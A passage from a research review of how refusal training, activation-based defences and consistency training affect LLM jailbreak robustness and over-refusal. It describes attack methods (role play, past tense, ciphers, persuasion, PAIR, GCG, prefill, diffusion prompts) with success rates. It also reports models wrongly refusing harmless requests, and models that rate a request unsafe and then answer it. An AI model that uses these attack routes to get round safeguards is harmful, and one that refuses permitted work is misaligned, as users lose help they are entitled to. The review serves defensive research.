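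Markasserithodi and colleagues do not give an XSTest result for the model before training. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (Wu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) found that the same starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, refused 14.4% of XSTest's harmless questions. The two papers' judges may differ, but CHASE training therefore probably caused most of the 55.6% failure rate.

The same disagreement occurs with defences that don't change the model's weights. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) compares a newer method with two defences that add protective text to the prompt. With either of these two defences, models refused less than 1% of science, maths and programming questions on average, but refusals on XSTest rose by 8 percentage points with one and 16 with the other.

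XSTest can also miss unnecessary refusals. The WildJailbreak model trained only on attack-shaped harmful prompts refused more than half of the harmless prompts of that shape, but only 7.2% of XSTest's harmless questions. With harmless counterparts in the training data, the XSTest figure was 6.8%. A developer who had used only XSTest would have missed the problem almost completely. XSTest's questions are short and direct, so they can reveal a model that overreacts to dangerous-sounding words, but not necessarily one that overreacts to long role-play prompts.

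Refusal rates also don't measure changes in answer quality. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, the CHASE model's score fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. The losses were greatest in maths, science and the humanities, while coding and extracting information from text held up well.

Markasserithodi and colleagues defend the refusals, arguing that the model refuses fiction and role play because attackers rely on them. They cite earlier work in which 98% of jailbreak prompts collected from users involved some kind of pretending. They also quote XSTest's creators, who thought it might be worth refusing unsafe requests in fictional settings to eliminate simple jailbreaks.

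This defence applies only to the questions about games and fictional characters, which account for 44 of the model's 139 failures on XSTest. The other 95 include questions with figures of speech, ambiguous words or harmless targets, such as how to "kill" a frozen computer program. Attackers do not depend on these kinds of questions. The added refusals also did not stop all simple jailbreaks. A set of handwritten role-play prompts from JailbreakBench still succeeded 27.8% of the time.

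### Choosing harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones

A harmful request usually has many harmless parts. For example, someone who wants a fake customer testimonial may politely ask for help making a video, and a model trained to refuse that request may learn to associate refusal with making videos. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls these harmless parts refusal triggers.

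In one test, researchers used GPT-4o to remove the harmful purpose from training requests while keeping everything else. A version of Llama 3 with its safety training removed refused 3.6% of these cleaned-up requests. After fine-tuning on the original harmful requests paired with refusals, and ordinary requests paired with helpful answers, it refused 71.4%. The rate fell to 64.3% when GPT-4o dropped one detail from each cleaned-up request, and to 45.4% when it could drop any number. The more closely a harmless request resembled one the model had learned to refuse, the more likely the model was to refuse it.

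Xue and colleagues then used the cleaned-up requests as training examples with helpful answers. They compared 248 of these matched examples with about 22,000 ordinary ones from Alpaca, keeping the harmful requests the same. The table gives their results for Llama 3, in percent. They counted refusals by searching for stock refusal phrases.

| Test | Before training | With Alpaca examples | With matched examples |
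|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless requests refused* | | | |
| Koala (general requests) | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| JailbreakBench, harmless half | 10.0 | 96.0 | 56.0 |
| School maths problems | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Database queries | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| *Harmful requests answered* | | | |
| SORRY-Bench | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |
| JailbreakBench, harmful half | 80.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
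| HEx-PHI | 84.6 | 0.0 | 2.1 |

The matched examples greatly reduced over-refusal, for a small loss of safety. This model still refused more often than before training on all five tests, although Xue and colleagues write that the matched examples brought refusals below that level. The comparison with Alpaca may make their method look better than it is. A model trained on thousands of helpful answers should not refuse 96% of school maths problems, so something may have gone wrong in that run. With reinforcement learning, the gap was smaller but still large. Refusals on JailbreakBench's harmless half rose from 10% to 67% with Alpaca and to 18% with the matched examples.

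A better-controlled comparison varied only how closely the harmless examples resembled the harmful ones. The model refused 21.1% of the Koala requests with the original matched examples, 54.6% with versions missing one detail, and 60.3% with the most loosely matched versions. The attack success rate on SORRY-Bench fell from 8.0% to about 4%.

Wu and colleagues found a case where adding harmless training examples in the same form as the attacks did not help. They put 250 harmful requests in seven kinds of wrapper and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to refuse them. Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard rose from 25.7% to 65.6%. Adding ordinary harmless requests to the training data raised the rate to 72.7%, and putting harmless requests in the same seven wrappers raised it to 76.0%.

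The choice of harmless requests probably explains this. Wu and colleagues took theirs from Alpaca, so harmful and harmless examples no longer differed in wrapper but still differed in topic. A model could learn to refuse whatever sounded dangerous, which would raise its refusals on OR-Bench-Hard. WildJailbreak's harmless prompts in attack form start from questions that resemble harmful ones, and Xue and colleagues' examples keep most of a harmful request's wording. Harmless examples may therefore need to match the attack examples in both form and subject. Wu and colleagues did not report how often their models refused harmless requests inside a wrapper, so the matching wrappers may have reduced those refusals, which OR-Bench-Hard does not measure.

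Changing the training objective as well as the data can reduce over-refusal. One method compares several wrapped versions of the same request and penalises the model if its tendency to refuse differs between them. It also pushes the model towards refusing the harmful groups and answering the harmless ones, and the training answers restate the request without its wrapper before responding. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 17.4% of OR-Bench-Hard, fewer than before, while its refusals of reworded harmful requests on SORRY-Bench rose from 22.1% to 46.7%. The result was sensitive to the settings, and a larger margin between the harmful and harmless groups raised over-refusal to 49.4%. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, over-refusal still rose, from 30.9% to 38.9%.

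### Giving a reason without a stock refusal

The wording of the refusals also affects over-refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, keeping the requests the same and changing only the answers. One version used a stock refusal phrase followed by a reason, another only the phrase, and a third only the reason.

Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of XSTest's harmless questions after training on the phrase and reason together, 48% after the phrase alone, and 71% after the reason alone. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 49%, 56% and 75%. Llama answered 80% when the reasons named the specific request, compared with 66% when they were general.

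Removing the stock phrase from the training answers reduced safety only slightly. The share of plain harmful requests that Llama answered rose from 2% to 6% on one set and stayed at 2% on another. On four jailbreak benchmarks, the average rate of harmful answers was 21% with the phrase and 20% without it.

Repeating the same opening in every safety example may matter more than the opening's wording. When the researchers put a cheerful thank-you in front of every reason, Llama answered only 44% of the XSTest questions, even though a thank-you is not a refusal. With 15 different refusal phrases instead of one, it answered 55%. If a fixed opening appears only in the safety examples, the model may easily learn to start with it and continue with a warning whenever a prompt contains a dangerous-sounding word.

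The researchers tested the link with particular words by training five models. Each model's training data used the stock phrase only in answers to requests that contained one chosen word, such as "shoot" or "steal". They asked each model 50 harmless questions about each of the five words. The differences for single words were mostly small, but for every word, the model trained to use the stock phrase with that word answered the fewest questions about it. If the phrase had no effect, the chance of this happening for all five words would be about 1 in 3,000.

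Gupta and colleagues measured a much larger negative effect on harmless requests, using prompts that themselves share a recognisable form. This experiment does not show whether giving reasons without a stock phrase would also reduce that effect, because the researchers did not add attack-style examples to the 256 harmful requests.

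## Keeping the examples but changing what the model is taught

Most refusal training pairs a harmful request with a stock refusal, which a model can learn to produce without learning much about why the request is harmful. The gaps that remain after a patch may therefore come partly from the answers in the training data, not only from the range of requests. Changing the wording of the answers does not seem to be enough. In *Refuse without Refusal*, removing the stock phrase and keeping the reason reduced over-refusal, but jailbreaks still drew harmful answers about as often. Other groups have made larger changes to what the model learns, sometimes without adding jailbreaks to the training data.

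### Sampling many answers to the same prompt

Wang and colleagues based their view that refusal-trained models have unused safety knowledge on a test that draws $N$ answers to each prompt. The paper does not spell out the scoring rule, but the natural reading is that an attack succeeds only if all $N$ answers are unsafe, so extra samples help the model and not the attacker. If a single answer to prompt $i$ is safe with probability $r_i$, the expected success rate over $M$ prompts is

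$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(1-r_i)^N.$$

The table gives the attack success rates, in percent, for two Llama-3.1 models trained on 5,000 plain refusals. The judge was Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta.

| Attack | 8B, one answer | 8B, best of 8 | 8B, best of 64 | 70B, one answer | 70B, best of 8 | 70B, best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play templates | 45.5 | 20.5 | 5.0 | 70.0 | 37.0 | 13.0 |
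| Self Cipher | 58.0 | 34.0 | 16.5 | 94.5 | 71.0 | 35.0 |
| Past tense | 50 | 32 | 20 | 40 | 29 | 17 |
| Persuasion | 92 | 64 | 32 | 72 | 48 | 14 |

These falls are large but hard to interpret. If every answer to a prompt were harmful and the judge wrongly rated 3% of harmful answers as safe, it would still rate at least one of 64 answers as safe about 86% of the time, and the model would seem able to produce a safe answer. An answer can also count as safe because it is vague or off topic. Sampling from a base model that had never learned to refuse would have shown how often this happens, but Wang and colleagues report no such comparison. The model also generated the single answers by always picking its most likely next token, so the switch to random sampling may explain part of the first drop.

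The model never answered some prompts safely, which is evidence against the idea that it has knowledge it isn't using. For most of the past-tense prompts that got no safe answer in 64 attempts, the 8B model's chance of answering safely on any one attempt was probably below 5%.

A more direct test is to keep the harmful requests, change the answers paired with them, and see whether the model improves.

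### Reasoning before the refusal

Wang and colleagues' method, Safety Reasoning with Guidelines, trains a model to reason about a request before it answers. They prepared the training data in four steps:

1. They put written guidelines in front of each harmful request. The guidelines ask for step-by-step reasoning, regular self-criticism, a safety score from 0 to 1, and a final answer that takes the score into account.
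2. GPT-4o wrote a reasoned response to each request.
3. One model checked that the reasoning followed the guidelines, and another that the response ended in a refusal. The researchers discarded responses that failed either check.
4. They removed the guidelines and trained a base model to produce the reasoning and the refusal from the request alone.

Users see only the final answer. The comparison models were trained on the same harmful requests, paired with direct refusals from GPT-4o. The table shows attack success rates in percent. A PAIR attack counts as successful if any of 60 prompts works, and the other tests use one answer per prompt.

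| Attack | 8B, direct refusals | 8B, reasoning | 70B, direct refusals | 70B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 3.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Role-play templates | 45.5 | 4.0 | 70.0 | 4.0 |
| Self Cipher | 58.0 | 0 | 94.5 | 0 |
| Past tense | 50 | 17 | 40 | 19 |
| Persuasion | 92 | 44 | 72 | 38 |
| PAIR | 96 | 68 | 94 | 58 |

The training requests included no jailbreaks, so none of the five attack families appeared in training. This is good evidence that the answers in the training data matter. When those answers included reasoning, a larger training set also lowered the success rate of every attack on every model, whereas adding direct refusals had made some attacks more successful.

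The protection is still incomplete. Past-tense attacks succeeded 17% of the time against the 8B model with only a single attempt per request. They succeeded 2% of the time or less, even with 20 attempts per request, against three of the four GPT-3.5 Turbo models that Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned on past-tense examples. The models and judges differ, but a developer worried about one known attack would probably get better protection by training on examples of that attack.

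Training on reasoning did little to stop role play until the reasoning included self-criticism and a safety score. In a smaller experiment with 800 harmful requests, role play succeeded on 31.5% of prompts after training on direct refusals and on 30.0% after training on reasoning without these two additions. Including both lowered the rate to 11.0%, and also requiring the final answer to follow from the score lowered it to 4.5%. In one example, the model trained without that last requirement gave its reasoning a safety score of zero and then answered the request anyway. OpenAI's o1 models had similarly acknowledged possible harm in past-tense requests before answering them. Reasoning without either addition nearly stopped Self Cipher, however, cutting its success rate from 50.0% to 2.5%.

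Wang and colleagues noticed that most successful PAIR prompts used invented roles or scenarios. After they added an instruction to stay alert to safety in virtual situations, PAIR's success rate fell from 68% to 14% on the 8B reasoning model and from 58% to 4% on the 70B one. The same instruction had no effect on the 8B model trained on direct refusals. The reasoning models were evidently better at applying a new rule, but the researchers wrote this rule after studying the attack, so it was also a patch for a known attack.

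The 8B reasoning model averaged 51.4% on coding, maths and tool use, slightly above the 49.1% for the one trained on direct refusals. Wang and colleagues report no test of over-refusal. This is a serious omission, because a model trained to check every request for danger may also refuse harmless ones.

OpenAI had already published a related method, deliberative alignment, in December 2024. It teaches a model to reason explicitly through written safety specifications before it answers. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) argue in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* that later jailbreaks are strong evidence that this approach has only partly worked. Some of those attacks exploit the reasoning itself, leading a model to identify a request as harmful and then generate reasons to answer it anyway.

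### Training on internal activations

Each layer of a model represents the text so far as long lists of numbers called activations. Some defences train these activations directly.

Representation rerouting, also known as circuit breakers, trains a model on both harmful and harmless text. Training changes the activations for harmful text until they point in a direction unrelated to the original one, and keeps the activations for harmless text roughly the same. A jailbreak may still get past the initial refusal, but the model should then be unable to continue the harmful answer coherently.

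Latent adversarial training instead looks for small disturbances to the activations that would make the model answer a harmful request, and trains the model to refuse despite them. If $x$ is the request and $\delta$ the disturbance, one common form of the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta}\Big(\log p_\theta(\text{harmful answer}\mid x,\delta)-\log p_\theta(\text{refusal}\mid x,\delta)\Big)\right].$$

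The inner step chooses the $\delta$ that most favours the harmful answer over the refusal. The outer step adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to favour the refusal again. Neither method needs a collection of jailbreaks, but both need examples of harmful content.

Wang and colleagues compared their reasoning training with two activation methods, rerouting and latent adversarial training, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Past-tense prompts succeeded 21% of the time against the starting model, 6% after reasoning training, and 2% after either activation method. Persuasion succeeded 32% of the time against the starting model, 26% after reasoning training, 4% after rerouting, and 2% after latent adversarial training. The other attacks almost always failed even against the starting model.

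On past-tense prompts, the difference between 6% and 2% is four prompts in 100, which could be chance. The persuasion gap is more convincing, even with only 50 prompts. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective, because Wang and colleagues downloaded the two activation-trained models from their developers, who had used their own training sets.

Obidov and colleagues compared training sets for one activation-based method, AttentionSwitch, and found that attack examples added little. Over-refusal was also nearly the same with plain harmful requests alone (10.3%) as with human-written jailbreaks and GCG prompts added (10.1%).

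### A harder test of the activation methods

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) gave a much less favourable picture of the two activation methods. The study tested versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 100 JailbreakBench requests, with several attempts per request, and included two demanding attacks. One makes random changes to the text of a request. The other uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text at any position, to write natural-looking prompts that fit a harmful answer.

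They also tried to improve on existing defences by training on prompts from the diffusion model. They used it to generate 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour in the training set and kept the 16 that worked best. They then trained on these prompts while perturbing the numbers that represent the input, a method closely related to latent adversarial training. The table shows attack success rates and the share of XSTest's harmless questions the model answered, both in percent. "Any attack" also includes sending the plain request repeatedly.

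| Training | GCG | PAIR | Random changes | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66 |
| Representation rerouting | 3 | 9 | 56 | 92 | 94 | 67 |
| Latent adversarial training | 9 | 15 | 0 | 94 | 94 | 44 |
| Input disturbances alone | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46 |
| Diffusion examples alone | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 54 |
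| Diffusion examples and disturbances | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46 |

Representation rerouting and latent adversarial training had seemed to stop almost every attack in Wang and colleagues' comparison, but diffusion prompts succeeded against them on more than 90% of requests. The extra attempts may explain some of the difference. Latent adversarial training also made the model answer fewer harmless questions, 44% instead of 66%. Rerouting does not seem to have caused a similar drop, but its training data included XSTest, so that score is weak evidence of how it would affect answers to other harmless questions.

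Examples and disturbances protected the model against different attacks. Training on diffusion examples alone cut the success rate of new diffusion prompts from 98% to 23%, but random changes still succeeded 88% of the time. Training with disturbances alone stopped the random changes, but diffusion prompts still succeeded 88% of the time. Only training with both greatly reduced the success of both attacks. The weakness therefore lies partly in the training objective and partly in the choice of examples.

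The combined method is still far from a general solution. The test's diffusion prompts came from the same kind of generator as the training examples, so the fall to 32% does not show that the method protects against a family of attacks absent from its training data. Hu and colleagues cite past-tense and translation attacks as reasons for developing the method, but their main results include neither.

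Hu and colleagues' experiment also helps with a question left open by Gupta and colleagues, who found that training on a model's hardest attack prompts reduced successful attacks but increased over-refusal. Hu and colleagues trained one model on the 16 most effective diffusion prompts per behaviour and another on the 16 least effective, then adjusted both to answer the same share of harmless questions. The model trained on effective prompts resisted 78% of diffusion attacks, and the other resisted 39%. Effective examples can improve resistance without making the model refuse more harmless questions.

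### Treating a disguised request like the plain one

Consistency training takes a model that refuses a plain harmful request but answers the same request inside a jailbreak, and trains it to treat both prompts alike. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of doing this in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*.

The output version trains the model to respond to the wrapped prompt with the refusal it gave to the plain one. This is close to an ordinary patch, since the training data still pairs jailbreaks with refusals. But the model generates the refusals itself and they address the particular request, so a developer does not have to write them or update them whenever the rules change.

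The activation version uses no answers. It makes the activations for the wrapped prompt match those that the original model had for the plain prompt. For each layer $l$ and each token position $t$ at the end of the prompt that the two versions share, it minimises the squared distance

$$\left\lVert h_{\theta,l,t}(\text{wrapped})-h_{\theta_0,l,t}(\text{plain})\right\rVert^2,$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $\theta$ the weights in training and $\theta_0$ the original weights.

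Irpan and colleagues generated several jailbreaks for each HarmBench request, using role play, added text and other wrappers. They kept only the pairs in which the model refused the plain request and answered the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 pairs per model. For comparison, they trained some models on refusals written by the previous generation of the same model family.

The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial Google model from 2025, and the open model Gemma 3 27B. The attack columns show the percentage of harmful prompts each model answered, and the last two columns show the percentage of harmless prompts it refused. ClearHarm is a set of plainly harmful requests, and WildJailbreak's harmless prompts look like attacks.

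| Model and training | ClearHarm attacks | WildGuardTest attacks | XSTest refused | WildJailbreak refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gemini 2.5 Flash* | | | | |
| Before training | 67.8 | 47.2 | 10.5 | 1.9 |
| Older model's refusals | 11.2 | 13.9 | 17.4 | 12.5 |
| Consistent outputs | 2.9 | 8.4 | 22.1 | 26.9 |
| Consistent activations | 52.2 | 24.0 | 18.6 | 4.8 |
| *Gemma 3 27B* | | | | |
| Before training | 76.4 | 55.5 | 7.0 | 2.9 |
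| Older model's refusals | 6.1 | 17.4 | 16.7 | 30.1 |
| Consistent outputs | 11.0 | 18.4 | 7.0 | 10.6 |
| Consistent activations | 56.3 | 38.7 | 5.8 | 0.0 |

The output version greatly reduced successful attacks on both models, but on Gemini it raised refusals of harmless prompts that resemble attacks from 1.9% to 26.9%. Irpan and colleagues added no harmless examples to the training data and expect that including some would reduce over-refusal. The over-refusal tests were small, with 86 XSTest questions and 105 WildJailbreak prompts.

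A model's own refusals are not clearly better training data than an older model's. The two mainly led to different trade-offs between safety and helpfulness. On Gemini, the model's own refusals stopped more attacks but caused more over-refusal, while on Gemma 3 27B both effects were reversed.

The tests are also weak evidence about unseen attacks, because they mixed jailbreaks seen in training with new ones and the paper doesn't report results for the new ones separately. Consistency training can also only teach the model to extend its behaviour on plain requests to disguised ones. If the model answers a plain harmful request, the method could train it to answer the disguised version too, so the researchers removed such cases.

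### Consistency training against an attacker that adapts

In Irpan and colleagues' jailbreak tests, training on outputs worked better than training on activations. Shah and colleagues found mostly the opposite on five small open models that reason before answering. For each model, they used the same training data for both methods: about 100 pairs of plain requests and PAIR jailbreaks, plus 100 harmless prompts. They then tested the models on new HarmBench requests.

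Both methods did well against fixed PAIR prompts. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model. This attacker succeeded almost every time against the untrained models, but its success rate fell to near zero against three of the models trained on activations. Training on outputs protected much less reliably, probably because the model has to learn to imitate long passages of reasoning, whereas the activation version trains only the few positions just before the reasoning begins. The models trained on activations could also refuse after the researchers replaced their reasoning with a passage that went along with the request, even though the training pairs included no such replacements. MMLU scores fell by only a few points, but MMLU does not measure over-refusal.

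Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, kept training on outputs but stopped using fixed answers. At each step, the model in training writes its own answer to the wrapped prompt. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain request, then scores every token of that answer. For token $y_t$, the score is

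$$\log p_\theta(y_t\mid \text{wrapped prompt},y_{<t})-\log p_{\theta_0}(y_t\mid \text{plain prompt},y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the earlier tokens of the answer. Suppose the model in training gives a 50% chance to a word that begins a helpful answer, and the frozen copy gives it 0.5%. The difference is $\log 100$, or about 4.6, and training makes that word less likely. The model therefore gets corrections for the mistakes it currently makes, instead of imitating answers prepared beforehand.

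Han and colleagues trained three open models on 100 pairs. They tested each model on 83 new requests, using an attacker trained against that model and allowed 40 attempts per request. Each cell lists the percentage before training, after training on fixed answers, and after training on the model's own answers.

| Model | Attack success | Maths (MATH-500) | Science (GPQA) | Instruction following (IFEval) |
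|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95 / 17 / 0 | 89 / 88 / 89 | 41 / 39 / 43 | 84 / 45 / 68 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 / 12 / 1 | 81 / 57 / 59 | 57 / 17 / 38 | 84 / 77 / 76 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94 / 0 / 0 | 91 / 7 / 88 | 63 / 4 / 58 | 74 / 10 / 62 |

The paper's main text gives lower attack success rates for the fixed-answer models, but the detailed results used here still favour the new method. Fixed answers stopped every attack on gpt-oss-20b only because they left the model almost useless. It scored 4% on a multiple-choice science test where guessing would give about 25%, so it must often have failed to choose an answer.

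However, Qwen3-8B lost about 22 points in maths and 19 in science with the new method, so "minimal capability degradation" is too generous a description. Han and colleagues give no over-refusal rates for the models trained against jailbreaks, and the drop in instruction following on all three models suggests that such a test was needed. Training the three models took about 16 hours with the new method, compared with 0.3 hours with fixed answers.

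The adaptive attacker made this a much harder test than replaying stored prompts, but its attacks stayed close to the family used in training. All the fixed jailbreaks used role play or invented scenarios, and the attacker received examples from the same collection. The near-perfect results therefore show that searching for new jailbreaks within that family mostly fails. The test did not include attacks that use ciphers, translation or the past tense.

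Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, tested transfer to prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. Before training, a prefill raised Gemma 3 27B's rate of harmful answers by 52 percentage points. After the model was trained for consistent outputs on ordinary jailbreaks, a prefill raised the rate by 34 points. Training on prefill examples removed the increase on both models tested, even for new requests. The version that trains for consistent activations did not work against prefills, and on Gemma the increase grew from 36 to 80 points. That version compares activations on the prompt, while a prefill acts on the answer.

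The jailbreak training barely changed the paper's ClearHarm score, from 0.49 to 0.51. This score is an attack success rate according to the main text, but the share of harmful requests refused according to an appendix. The discrepancy hardly matters for the jailbreak-trained model, but another model, trained to stay calm when users repeatedly rejected its answers, went from 0.49 to 0.87. Depending on which description is right, that training either made the model much safer or removed most of its resistance to harmful requests.

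## Why a patch can stay narrow: model internals and theory

A patch by example often protects a model when the same reformulation is applied to new topics, but it protects much less reliably against other reformulations. Researchers have tried to explain this by comparing how a model represents training prompts and attacks, by looking for the components that a particular attack exploits, and by counting the rewordings a patch would have to cover. The studies of model internals below required access to the numbers inside the model, so they used open models, all with at most 14 billion parameters.

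### A bound on the error for unseen attacks

Wang and colleagues borrow a result from domain adaptation, the study of models that train on one kind of data and then face another. Its informal version is

$$\epsilon_{\text{test}}(M)\;\le\;\epsilon_{\text{train}}(M)+d_M(p_{\text{train}},p_{\text{test}})+\lambda.$$

The error of a model $M$ on the test data is at most its error on the training data, plus the distance between the two kinds of data in the model's representation, plus a remainder.

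- The training error $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$ is the share of mistakes on prompts like those in training. For ordinary refusal training, these are plain harmful requests that the model answers.
- The distance $d_M$ is small if the model's activations look much the same for training prompts and test prompts, and large if they look very different.
- The remainder $\lambda$ is, in the 2006 theorem behind this bound, the combined error on both kinds of data of the best single rule available to the model.

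Suppose the training error is 4%, the distance is 50 percentage points and the remainder is 1%. The bound is then 55%. Adding many more plain refusals might cut the training error to 1%, but the bound would still be 52%. Wang and colleagues' results fit this pattern. With 5,000 refusals instead of 800, their 8B model answered fewer plain harmful requests but more role-play prompts.

Adding past-tense refusals works differently, because it should bring the training data closer to past-tense attacks but may leave it just as far from attacks that use ciphers or role play.

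The bound is an upper limit, so a large distance does not mean the error will be high. A model could represent harmful English and Welsh requests very differently and still refuse both. Wang and colleagues count only harmful answers as errors, so a model that refuses everything has zero error on any data. If wrongful refusals also count, a short distance does not guarantee a low error. A model that represented all prompts identically would have a distance of zero, but the remainder would be large because the model could not tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

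### Maps of the model's activations

Wang and colleagues show the distance visually rather than calculating it. They took activations from the 22nd layer of several models and used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most, to plot each prompt as a point in two dimensions.

In the model trained on direct refusals, plain harmful requests formed a group well apart from helpful instructions, but attacks of kinds missing from the training data lay among the helpful instructions. In models trained with latent adversarial training or representation rerouting, all the attacks lay apart from the helpful instructions and closer to the plain harmful requests. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model learns superficial shortcuts from direct refusals and a more robust representation from the other two methods.

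The maps are suggestive, but each keeps only two combinations of the 4,096 numbers that make up an activation in a Llama model of this size. Attacks and helpful instructions that overlap on a map could be completely separate in a direction it leaves out. If two groups do separate on a map, the difference between them is real, but that difference may not affect whether the model refuses.

The maps also show only selected attacks. In later tests by Hu and colleagues, prompts written by a diffusion model broke both kinds of activation-trained model on most requests, despite the clear separation on the maps. The mapped models probably differed in starting point and training data as well as training objective, so the objective may not explain the whole contrast.

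### Why languages might transfer when tenses do not

Andriushchenko and Flammarion use a similar idea to explain why safety training in English often carries over to other languages but not to the past tense. They suggest that a model represents the same concept similarly in different languages, whereas different tenses "necessarily require distinct representations". In terms of the bound, a translated request would be close to the original, and a past-tense request would be further away.

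Parts of this hypothesis look doubtful. A model must track a request's language as well as its tense, or it could not reply in the right language. Changing either one therefore leaves some trace in the activations, but that trace matters here only if it affects refusal. Future-tense requests also differ from present-tense ones, yet they succeeded against Claude-3.5 Sonnet far less often than past-tense ones. The evidence on languages is also weaker than it seems, because one of the two studies that Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite for transfer between languages measured toxic text, not refusals, and translation into languages with little online text is itself a known attack.

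Researchers could test this directly by translating a set of harmful requests into several languages and rewriting them in the past and future tenses. They could then measure how far the model's internal representation of each version is from that of the original, and check whether this distance predicts how often the model stops refusing. They could start with Li and colleagues' measure of sentence similarity, which partly predicted how well toxicity training transferred between languages.

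A correlation would not be enough evidence, because unusual wordings might be both distant and poorly covered by refusal training. A stronger test would be to set only the part of the activations that carries tense to its present-tense value and check whether the refusals return. An easier test would use an ordinary patch. If languages share representations, a model trained to refuse past-tense requests in English should also refuse them in French.

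### Attention heads involved in the past-tense attack

*ASGUARD* comes closest to the stronger test. Park and colleagues looked for attention heads that matter only when the past-tense attack succeeds:

1. They rewrote 100 harmful requests in the present and past tenses, 20 times each. They then collected cases where the model refused the present-tense version but answered the past-tense one, and cases where it refused both.
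2. For each pair, they estimated how much every connection between components contributed to the difference in the model's output. The estimate multiplies the change in a component's activation by the sensitivity of the output to that change.
3. They kept the connections with the highest scores and listed the heads that appeared when the attack worked but not when it failed.

The list for Llama-3.1-8B has 11 of the model's 1,024 heads. Setting the output of the listed heads to zero lowered the success rate of past-tense attacks by 4 to 13 percentage points across the four models, while zeroing the same number of random heads lowered it by only 1 or 2 points. Heads that earlier work had linked to recalling time-specific facts were not on the lists, and zeroing them had almost no effect.

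The listed heads therefore seem to play a part in the attack, but not the main one. The effect was largest on Llama, where the success rate fell from 42% to 29%, still more than two thirds of the original rate. The smallest drop was on Gemma-2-9B, from 38% to 34%, which could easily be chance with only 100 requests.

It is also unclear how closely these heads are tied to tense. In the successful cases, Park and colleagues compared a past-tense request followed by a harmful answer with a present-tense request followed by a refusal. In the failed cases, both requests were followed by refusals. Some of the listed heads may therefore respond to the harmful answer instead of the tense. When they predicted a prompt's tense from a single head in Llama, the best head gave 77% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and some of the 11 were no better than guessing.

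### What the repair changes

Park and colleagues turned this analysis into a three-step repair:

1. Find the heads, as above.
2. Multiply each number in a head's output by its own learned factor. Training adjusts these factors to make the model refuse past-tense attacks, and leaves everything else in the model unchanged. For Llama, this means 11 heads with 128 factors each, or 1,408 numbers.
3. Keep the factors in place while fine-tuning the rest of the model on refusals of past-tense requests, then remove them. The idea is to make the model learn a way of refusing that does not depend on the heads that the attack exploits.

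The table gives the percentage before any change, with the heads switched off, with the factors alone, and after the full repair.

| Model | Heads found | Past-tense success | Refusal on OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 42 → 29 → 13 → 8 | 28.9 → 34.7 → 66.2 → 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 51 → 41 → 37 → 8 | 12.9 → 14.6 → 42.6 → 70.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9 | 38 → 34 → 26 → 19 | 70.5 → 73.6 → 72.4 → 88.0 |
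| OLMo-2-7B | 10 | 28 → 22 → 17 → 9 | 43.5 → 45.1 → 48.8 → 69.2 |

The full repair greatly reduced the attack's success on three of the models and halved it on Gemma, while leaving general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, almost unchanged. Over-refusal rose less than with the 30% mix of plain fine-tuning, but Llama still refused more than twice as many harmless prompts as before, and Qwen more than five times as many. Park and colleagues nevertheless describe the method as surgical and say that it minimises over-refusal. As with plain fine-tuning, the training and test requests probably overlapped, which would make the repair look more effective against the attack than it is.

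A control experiment on Llama casts more doubt on the surgical description. Park and colleagues applied the same repair to ten random heads that had not appeared in their analysis of either successful or failed attacks. The past-tense success rate fell to 5%, lower than with the chosen heads, but refusals on OR-Bench-Hard rose to 89.0%, compared with 66.8% for the chosen heads. So the repair can stop the attack without the right heads, and the benefit of choosing them seems to be fewer wrongful refusals.

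Even that benefit is uncertain, because it depends on one random set of heads in one model, and the factors alone gave a different result. With the chosen heads, they cut the attack's success to 13%, compared with 25% for random heads, but over-refusal was higher, at 66.2% compared with 43.3%.

After the full repair, Park and colleagues repeated their search on Llama, and 10 of the 11 heads no longer appeared. They also report that some heads became better at detecting tense, which they take as a sign that the repair sharpened those heads' function. Their example is a rise from 71.88% to 73.44%. These figures match 46/64 and 47/64, so if the test had 64 prompts, the improvement was a single prompt.

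### One cause or several

The same analysis of two other attacks on Llama found four heads for GCG and two for LogiBreak, the attack that uses formal logic. The only overlap among the three lists was one head shared by GCG and the past-tense attack. Separate repairs cut GCG's success rate from 15% to 1% and LogiBreak's from 30% to 13%. Taken alone, the lists suggest that each attack exploits its own small set of components, which would explain why patches stay narrow.

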